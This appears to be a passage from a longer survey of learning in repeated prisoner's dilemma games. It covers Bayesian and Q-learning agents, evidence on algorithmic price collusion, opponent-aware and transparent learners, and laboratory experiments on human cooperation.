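A more sophisticated learner could start with beliefs about the opponent's whole strategy and update them after each round using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), assuming that they always choose the best plan given their beliefs. They proved that if no player's beliefs give zero probability to a course of play that could actually happen, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

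The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and each player believes that the other uses either grim trigger or "always defect". A player who cooperates in the first round and then responds to the other's move expects 30 against grim trigger and 9 against a defector. Defecting from the start earns 14 against grim trigger and 10 against a defector. Cooperating first is therefore better if the player assigns grim trigger a probability above 1/17.

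If both players start above that level, both cooperate, each concludes that the other is playing grim trigger, and they cooperate from then on. If both start below it, both defect forever. Grim trigger would also defect after the first round, so neither player learns what cooperation would have earned. In both cases the players predict each other correctly and reach an equilibrium, but the cooperating pair earns three times as much as the defecting pair.

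### Q-learning with a memory of one round

Q-learning requires no beliefs about the opponent. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the discounted total it expects from making move a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. If the situation is the outcome of the last round, the table has four situations, two moves and so eight numbers. After each round, the algorithm updates the number for the move it has just made:

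new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × the best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The algorithm usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by making the other one.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied two copies of a Q-learner that share one table. Without memory, the learners have no stable table that ranks cooperation above defection. With a memory of one round, three rules are stable ("always defect", grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift), but tit for tat is not.

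Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if δ > (T − R)/(R − P), which is impossible with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that two learners who begin by always defecting can learn to play win-stay, lose-shift. The following starting estimates meet the conditions of the proof when T is 4, the other payoffs are unchanged and δ is 0.9.

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
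|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 15 | 18 |
| Both cooperated | 22 | 25 |

Without exploration, the learners go through three phases:

1. Both defect and earn 1 per round. Endless defection is worth only 10, so the estimate of 18 falls. Once it drops below 15, both learners cooperate after a round of mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, because 25 is more than 22, so they alternate between earning 3 and earning 1. This pattern is worth about 19.5 from the round in which they defect, so the estimate of 25 falls too. Once it drops below 22, they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.
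3. They now cooperate in every round, and the estimate of 22 rises towards 30. They have no reason to change again.

The outcome depends on the starting values. If the estimate of 15 had been 9, the estimate for defecting would never have fallen below it, and the learners would have defected forever. If the estimate of 22 had been 19, they would have kept alternating.

Sharing a table also makes the problem easier. Without exploration, the two copies always make the same move, so neither exploits the other and the payoffs T and S don't affect what they learn. A second theorem adds exploration and shows that if α and ε are small enough, the learners very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule of phase 2. In simulations with δ = 0.6, the learners cooperated more often when α and ε were smaller, and never when ε was 0.2. A small neural network used in place of the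 table also learned win-stay, lose-shift after pretraining against a random opponent. Bertrand and colleagues could not extend the proof to learners with separate tables. They cite earlier simulations in which such learners cooperated most of the time but kept changing their strategies.

### Algorithms that set prices

Two competing firms face a similar dilemma with more than two possible moves. Each gains immediately by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested pairs of Q-learners on this problem in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

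Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game) to just above the monopoly price. It remembered both firms' last prices, so its table held 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 situations. δ was 0.95. The algorithms chose at random at first and explored less over time. The researchers stopped each session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

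The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they ended up with 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. In the main experiment, the share was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single period. The other lowered its price in response. After a short price war, both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the firm that made it, typically by 3 or 4 percent. The researchers never saw grim trigger. While the algorithms are still exploring, one will sooner or later cut its price by chance, and with grim trigger both would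 then be stuck at low prices.

### Do the algorithms punish, or have they failed to learn?

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Prices can also stay high because an algorithm has failed to find a profitable price cut. A firm would probably replace such an algorithm, and a rival with a better one could exploit it.

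Calvano and colleagues had some evidence against this second explanation. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the extra profit fell to 16 percent of the monopoly level. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish, also earned little extra profit. However, John Asker and colleagues found high prices among Q-learners that had no memory or gave no weight to future profits.

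Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore. Asker's algorithms started with profit estimates far above anything they could earn. Each price they tried earned less than estimated, so they switched to another until the estimates had fallen to realistic levels. They could then settle on a high price without learning that a cut would be more profitable. Algorithms that explored at random set competitive prices when they had no memory or a very low δ. With a memory and a high δ, they set high prices and responded to cuts with price wars. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues also relies on optimistic starting values, but its learners end up with a rule that punishes defection and is an equilibrium when all players use it.

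Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price war also follows when one algorithm raises its price, which does its rival no harm. Calvano and colleagues answered that grim trigger can also punish any departure from the agreed price, up or down, but called the finding puzzling for algorithms that learn by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then switched off their learning and examined the finished strategies. They reproduced the price war after a forced price cut in nearly every pair, but in 94 percent of pairs the rival also lowered its price after a forced rise. In 89 percent of pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from each of the 225 situations, so in those pairs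 the return to high prices would have followed any disturbance.

This finding doesn't rule out punishment, since Fudenberg and Maskin's players also return to their original path after any deviation. The evidence on incentives is stronger. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan against each partner's fixed strategy, including plans that keep deviating. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than the algorithm's own strategy. Both algorithms were already playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

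Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test checked only a single price change, after which the algorithm returned to its usual strategy. They also trained their own algorithms for a fixed two million periods instead of until the strategies settled. When they retrained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

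The algorithms' strategies also worked only with the partners they had trained with. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. When the researchers paired algorithms from different pairs, the average fell to 0.13. Against a program that keeps its price high until it is undercut and then punishes permanently, 77 percent of the algorithms undercut it within four periods. Calvano and colleagues had let newly paired algorithms keep learning, and profits partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods.

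The high prices are therefore real, and a brief price cut brings a costly response. But most of these strategies are not in equilibrium, because a firm could profit from a well-planned deviation. Like Kalai and Lehrer's pessimistic players, the algorithms keep their strategies partly because they no longer try anything that would show them a better choice.

Other algorithms have learned simpler rules. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners in a stylised market learned to play win-stay, lose-shift. The Q-learner in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for one period, which was enough to make colluding with it more profitable than undercutting it.

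Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer type of algorithm that can choose any price instead of one from a short list. It could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the rest, profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to heavily affect how close a pair comes to equilibrium.

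### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, which gives the software data to learn from and lets rivals see every price cut. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to compare stations before and after they adopted the software.

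The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team measured how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

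Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but stations without local competitors saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

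This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a tool that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this behavior to a punishment strategy.

The study can't show how the software produced the higher margins. The researchers didn't see the algorithms, and they don't know whether competing stations bought the same software, in which case a common supplier could have coordinated their prices. They also can't tell whether the stations' strategies were in equilibrium, which is difficult to establish even in a simulation where researchers can see every estimate.

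### Learning that allows for the opponent's learning

A Q-learner treats its opponent as part of its surroundings, although the opponent is usually learning too. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built a method around this fact in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), known as LOLA. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be Row's expected payoff when the numbers θ₁ determine Row's strategy and θ₂ determine Column's. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead tries to raise

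V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that Column is about to take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, so Row can choose a strategy that teaches Column to cooperate. If Row returns cooperation, for example, Column's next step will be towards cooperating more. Two LOLA learners arrived at tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while two ordinary learners ended in defection.

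LOLA has to assume how the opponent learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that such assumptions are rigid and become inconsistent when the opponent also anticipates its partner's learning. Later methods avoided these assumptions by dividing the agents into naive learners, which adjust often, and slower learners, which watch the naive ones adjust. By varying the opponents, Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without either the assumptions or this division.

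### Learning from varied opponents

In Weis and colleagues' experiments, each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The learning agents were small neural networks that received the full record of the current game. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed rule whose probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random for each rule. The agents' input did not identify which kind of opponent they faced.

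During a game, an agent's moves could change as it saw more of the opponent's play, even though its parameters stayed fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training then updated the parameters between games.

The researchers tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard method that makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected. The second trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move and favours the move with the better simulated results. This is a practical version of the self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues described. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other, so their cooperation doesn't depend on self-prediction.

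The agents cooperated only when they had to work out who their opponent was. When the researchers removed the fixed rules and trained the agents only against each other, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed rules but told each agent its opponent's identity at the start, including the exact probabilities if the opponent was a fixed rule. An agent with this information could use a separate strategy for each kind of opponent and did not need to adapt during the game.

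The researchers explain the result as a sequence, based on a mechanism from earlier work on learning-aware agents, and they tested each step separately:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the random fixed rules. It learned to recognise an opponent's rule during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to play so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate on unequal terms, much as an extortionate rule does. With the predictive method, it earned about 0.9 per round. With A2C it earned about 1.25, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation.
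3. **Mutual cooperation.** They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

In the mixed training, a single agent plays both parts. It must stay adaptable to do well against the fixed rules, so it and the other learning agents are open to pressure from each other. Partway through this training, agents tried to extort their opponents at the start of a game and then cooperated more, which supports the explanation.

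The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortionate agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random numbers used in training. Another limitation is the fixed length of 100 rounds, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for an endless game. They consider this adequate for networks this small, but a more capable learner might discover backward induction.

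### Learners that read each other's parameters

Learners can also cooperate in a one-shot game if each one's behaviour depends on the other's parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced the programs of a program game with numbers. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the opponent's number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the opponent's number. At γ = 0 the players can't respond to each other at all. The players improve their numbers by small steps, each in the direction that raises its own payoff. These steps are not rounds of a repeated game, because only the final numbers determine how the single game is played.

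Suppose that both numbers are 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. If Row raises its number by a small amount h, three things follow:

1. Row's probability of cooperating rises by h/4, the slope of σ at 0 being 1/4. Column's rises by γh/4.
2. Row's own cooperation costs it something. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, switching from defection to cooperation changes Row's payoff by (R + S − T − P)/2, which is −1.5 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
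3. Column's cooperation benefits Row. Since Row also cooperates half the time, a switch by Column from defection to cooperation is worth (R + T − P − S)/2 to Row, or 3.5.

Row's payoff therefore changes by (h/4)(−1.5 + 3.5γ). Raising the number pays if γ is above

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

Todorov and colleagues ran simulations with 100 values of γ from 0 to 1.5, starting the learners close to 0 each time. Average cooperation passed one half very near the predicted threshold.

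The threshold applies only to the first steps. Close to full cooperation, the same calculation gives a threshold of (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3, as for tit for tat. This threshold also covers only small changes, and larger ones may still raise a learner's payoff. At γ = 0.7, the learners can move towards full cooperation with both numbers at 5, but this isn't an equilibrium. If Row lowers its number to −4.5, Row cooperates only 27 percent of the time while Column still cooperates 86 percent of the time, and Row's payoff rises from about 3 to about 3.95. A learner that takes small steps wouldn't find this deviation, much as the pricing algorithms missed their best plans.

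At γ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium. But when the coupling is above 1, a player's behaviour depends more on the opponent's number than on its own, so lowering its number mainly makes the opponent defect. The researchers imposed this coupling on both players, which removes much of the difficulty that CliqueBot and DupocBot solve through their design.

Players also learned the coupling, using a small neural network in place of the simple formula. Those that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, but those that started with no sensitivity to either number did not reliably do so. This fits the threshold, because a player gains from raising its number only if the opponent already responds to it. Networks whose only input was how similar they were had the same difficulty when they started at random.

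Adrian Hutter combined transparency with opponent-aware learning in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020). Hutter's agents can predict how the opponent will play against them. As with ε-grounded FairBot, each agent has a small chance of ignoring its opponent, which stops them from predicting each other without end. The agents also anticipate each other's learning steps, using LOLA or a related method. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this combination reliably led to mutual cooperation.

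The agents did much worse in the game of chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Each agent tried to steer the other's learning towards the equilibrium it preferred, and some pairs ended with the worst outcome for both.

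## Experiments with human players

Flood and Dresher's experiment in 1950 had a single pair of players. Economists have since paid thousands of subjects to play similar games, to find out whether people respond to the chance of further rounds and how their play changes with experience. To keep subjects from knowing which round is the last, they have a computer continue the game after each round with probability δ.

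Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found that δ had only a modest effect on cooperation. As δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent. Their subjects played only one repeated game at each δ, and later work suggests that this lack of experience mattered. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 later papers with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For payoffs like Roth and Murnighan's, they estimated that the same increase in δ raises cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a subject's first repeated game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

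### The effect of δ and the payoffs

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), 266 New York University students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games through a computer, with a new, randomly chosen partner for each game. The payoffs in points were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. R was combined with a δ of either 1/2 or 3/4, and each student faced only one combination. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a repeated game.

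| R | Lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation | First repeated game, δ = 1/2 | First repeated game, δ = 3/4 | All repeated games, δ = 1/2 | All repeated games, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 34% | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 54% | 37% | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 57% | 57% | 39% | 85% |

In their first repeated game, students cooperated no more at δ = 3/4 than at δ = 1/2. But over the whole session, they cooperated more at the higher δ for every value of R.

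Cooperation can't be part of an equilibrium when R is 32 and δ is 1/2, and students in that condition learned to defect. They cooperated in the first round of 29 percent of the repeated games that began within the first ten rounds of the session, but under 6 percent of those that began after 110 rounds. In the other five conditions together, first-round cooperation rose only from 39 to 50 percent. Of the 15 sessions in those conditions, seven ended with more cooperation than they began with and eight with less.

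Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that an equilibrium with cooperation may be necessary for experienced players to cooperate, but is not sufficient. The pooled data support this. By the seventh repeated game, 49 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when such an equilibrium existed, compared with 14 percent when it did not.

### The risk of cooperating first

A player who cooperates in the first round loses P − S if the other player defects. The equilibrium threshold doesn't include this loss because it is calculated for the case where the other player uses grim trigger, but subjects in an experiment don't know the other player's strategy.

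Dal Bó and Fréchette measure the risk of cooperating by imagining a player who must choose between grim trigger and "always defect", and who thinks the partner is choosing between the same two strategies. They calculate how likely the partner must be to use grim trigger for the two strategies to have the same expected payoff. The higher this break-even probability, the riskier it is to cooperate.

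With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger earns 1 point less in total than "always defect" against a defector. Against another grim-trigger player, it earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more. The break-even probability is therefore

p = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but p is 1, so only a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate has reason to try it. At δ = 0.6, p is 1/2, at 0.75 it is 1/5, and at 0.9 it is 1/17, the figure that separated Kalai and Lehrer's optimistic learners from their pessimistic ones. When p is below 1/2, economists call cooperation risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play either strategy.

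In the 2011 experiment, the break-even probability was 16 percent in the condition with the most cooperation, and 27 and 38 percent in the conditions with the second and third most. It was above 70 percent in two of the other three conditions, and in the last, players could not justify cooperating whatever they believed about their partner.

The measure also explains why S matters, even though S doesn't appear in the threshold for grim trigger. One treatment in the pooled data was equivalent to changing S from 0 to −15 in the usual payoffs, with δ at 0.75. Grim trigger could still sustain cooperation, but the change raised the break-even probability from 20 to 80 percent, and subjects cooperated very little.

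Even where cooperation was risk dominant, only 63 percent of subjects in the pooled data cooperated in the first round by the fifteenth repeated game. Some of the remaining variation came from luck. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. A few early encounters can therefore push a group towards either cooperation or defection when beliefs start close to the break-even point.

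### Which strategies people use

Researchers can see a subject's moves but not the strategy behind them. Two players who cooperate throughout might each be using grim trigger, tit for tat or unconditional cooperation, because these rules differ only after a defection. One solution is to ask subjects for a complete plan. Another is to list likely strategies and estimate which mix of them, allowing for occasional mistakes, best fits subjects' moves across many games.

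Both methods point to the same few strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed 17 treatments and found that "always defect", grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most strategies in 15 of them. The mix depends on δ. When researchers asked subjects for their plans under the R = 32 payoffs, 47 percent chose "always defect" at δ = 3/4 and 14 percent at δ = 0.9, while the share choosing tit for tat rose from 10 to 39 percent.

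The strategies players chose don't follow the theory closely. Tit for tat was common, although it is not subgame perfect. Win-stay, lose-shift never accounted for a sizeable share of strategies, although it did well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations and Q-learners can learn it. Unconditional cooperation was rare in nearly every treatment, so most cooperators were prepared to punish defection.

Some subjects may randomise instead of following a fixed rule. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, let subjects specify random strategies, and a majority did. As subjects gained experience, they randomised less and moved towards the same three rules.

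### A robot that plays grim trigger

Two people may fail to cooperate because they doubt each other or because one of them has misjudged the value of future rounds. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) separated these explanations by replacing one player with a computer. They told subjects that the computer would play grim trigger, tested their understanding with a quiz, and showed them the computer's next move before they chose their own.

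The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, so cooperating in every round was best when δ was above 1/2, and defecting in every round was best below that. Each subject played 24 repeated games, four at each of six values of δ. The subjects were 100 students and 149 workers from an online job site.

The students' first-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. The online workers' rose less, from 26 to 74 percent. Duffy and colleagues estimated from the pooled data on human pairs that over the same range of δ, cooperation would rise from 46 to 56 percent among beginners and from 16 to 63 percent after 25 repeated games. Doubt about the partner therefore seems to partly explain why human pairs respond weakly to δ. The comparison isn't exact, because Duffy's subjects saw all six values of δ, which may have drawn their attention to the differences.

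With a known opponent, there is only one best plan at each δ, and subjects have little reason to be kind to a computer. Deviations from it are therefore probably mistakes, and nearly everyone made some. Only two students and one online worker chose correctly in all 48 rounds. At δ = 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, although defecting paid more. About half of each group also cooperated at least once after defecting, which earns nothing against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection.

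Some subjects began by cooperating and then defected, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. Guessing can't help, since the chance of another round is the same after every round. This behavior became more common with experience. In ordinary experiments, researchers could easily mistake it for distrust of the partner.

Later laboratory sessions with higher values of δ gave similar results. At δ = 0.85, 78 percent of students cooperated in the first round, and the rest defected even though they had no reason to doubt their opponent.

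The experiment also partly tests cooperation through code reading. Like a program that reads its opponent's code, the subjects knew before their first move how the other player would respond to anything they did. Most of them used this information, though with many errors. But the robot couldn't read the subjects' plans, so it could punish a defection only in the next round, and cooperation still depended on δ.

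### When the last round is known

Backward induction predicts that players who know when the game will end defect from the start. Early experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn to do this. As they gained experience, players in an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker planned to defect earlier, while those in one by James Andreoni and John Miller first defected later.

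Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Each subject in the new experiment played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, and 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

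| Version | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Subjects quickly learned to defect in the last round, but in the longer games they also learned to cooperate more in the first round. Embrey and colleagues explain this with threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, and defects from then on. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. The share of subjects whose play fitted a threshold strategy rose from 60 percent in the first repeated game to 85 percent in the last. As subjects adopted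 these strategies, they stopped defecting in the early rounds.

Once players use threshold strategies, cooperation starts to break down, because each player gains by defecting one round before the partner does. In the easy eight-round games, among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier for every ten repeated games played. Average cooperation can therefore rise or fall with experience, depending on whether subjects are still adopting threshold strategies or already defecting earlier, which could explain why the older studies disagreed.

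Cooperation can decline very slowly. The researchers fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 repeated games. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation was still declining at the end, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent for a long time. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easy version the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent within 50 games. Most of the gap is therefore due to the payoffs rather than to differences between the two groups of subjects.

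A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, while the possible loss from cooperating first stays the same. Embrey and colleagues tested this against the common assumption that people cooperate in long games because backward induction takes too many steps. They chose payoffs so that the difficult eight-round version and the easy four-round version had the same break-even probability, about 41 percent. First-round cooperation was about the same in both.

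By this measure, a known end makes no difference to the first move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the break-even probability is 1/17 both in a game of exactly ten rounds and in an open-ended game with an expected length of ten. Yet Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared open-ended games with fixed ones of the same expected length and found more cooperation in the open-ended games. A later study of contributions to a public good found no difference in average contributions, though they fell more towards the end of fixed games. Subjects seem to expect this drop. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, and they changed differently over the course of play in fixed and open-ended games.

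Andreoni and Miller's experiment also tested Kreps and colleagues' explanation that a small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player sustains cooperation. Subjects had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat in some sessions and a 0.1 percent chance in others. They cooperated more when the chance was higher, as the theory predicts. In Embrey and colleagues' simulations, however, removing the most cooperative subjects had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unravelled.

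### One-shot games

Some people cooperate even when they will never meet the other player again. In the one-shot games that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, subjects faced a new partner in each game, and between 5 and 42 percent of them still cooperated in their seventh. The rate depended on the payoffs, although defection was the dominant strategy in every game.

In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) examined how cooperation depends on payoffs, using 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk, (P − S)/P, is the share of the mutual-defection payoff P that a player loses by cooperating against a defector. Temptation, (T − R)/T, is the share of the payoff T for defecting against a cooperator that a player gives up by cooperating instead. Risk best explained the variation in cooperation rates among one-shot games, while temptation best explained it among games with a known number of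 rounds. Mengel concluded that policies to encourage cooperation should try to reduce its risk.

In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) question the effect of risk that Mengel found in one-shot games. Some games in Mengel's data were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others the players would have earned more in total if only one of them defected than if both cooperated. In the 36 games without either feature, the estimated effect of risk was more than four fifths smaller and no longer statistically significant, though 36 games are too few to rule out an effect.

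The researchers then varied the payoffs. In their main experiments, they kept R at 500 and chose the other payoffs so that they could change risk, temptation or the gain from mutual cooperation without changing the other two. Students and online workers each played all eight games and learned the outcomes only at the end. Another 1,609 online workers played just one game each. For each comparison, the table gives the average cooperation rate across the games on each side.

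| Change | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain from mutual cooperation (P falls from 400 to 200) | 32% to 42% | 46% to 52% | 52% to 59% |
| More temptation (T rises from 600 to 800) | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| More risk (S falls) | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |

Only the gain from mutual cooperation had a clear effect in all three groups. Temptation mattered when participants could compare several games, and risk had no significant effect in any group. These experiments changed one feature at a time, so they are better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of studies that also differed in instructions and participants. They give little support to reducing risk as a way to increase cooperation, at least in one-shot encounters where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

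A common explanation for one-shot cooperation is that people care about the other player's payoff. Suppose a player values each point the other gets as much as w points of their own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation requires w to be at least 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so 1/4 is enough. A moderately altruistic player, with w between 1/4 and 2/3, would therefore cooperate only with defectors, because cooperation helps defectors more than it helps cooperators.

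In all of Gächter and colleagues' main experiments, participants who thought the other player was more likely to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. This fits a preference for returning cooperation better than it fits simple altruism. But the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who have already decided to cooperate may assume that others will too.

Other explanations predict the same pattern. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players also have more reason to cooperate when they expect cooperation, and Hofstadter's superrational players expect others to choose as they do. Superrationality explains the effect of the payoffs less well, since a fully superrational player would cooperate in all eight games, however large the gain from defecting.

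Some cooperation in one-shot games is probably error. Duffy's subjects often cooperated with a computer when it cost them money, and neither kindness nor a wish to return favours explains this well. Embrey and colleagues cite a similar finding from a public goods game, in which comparing play against people with play against computers suggested that much apparent generosity was due to misunderstanding. But errors alone can't easily explain why participants cooperated more when they expected others to cooperate.

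### Binding offers and submitted plans

People can also change a one-shot game by making a binding promise before they play. In 2007 Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin studied a two-stage prisoner's dilemma in which players could first commit to pay each other for cooperating and then chose their moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite it as a case in which subjects often reached the efficient outcome, while subjects in many other experiments failed to coordinate on it.

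Such offers can work by making cooperation the dominant strategy. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player has promised to pay the other 2.1 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but must pay 2.1, which leaves 2.9. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 2.1 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and doesn't have to trust the other's intentions or expect to meet again.

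These offers resemble the conditional commitments that Kalai and colleagues described, in that they are binding and depend on what the other player does. But each offer depends on the other player's move, not their offer, and both players can still defect in the second stage, unlike players who have submitted programs.

The experiments that asked subjects for complete plans share another feature with program games. A subject who submits tit for tat has in effect written a short program, although it reads the other player's earlier moves rather than the other player's program.
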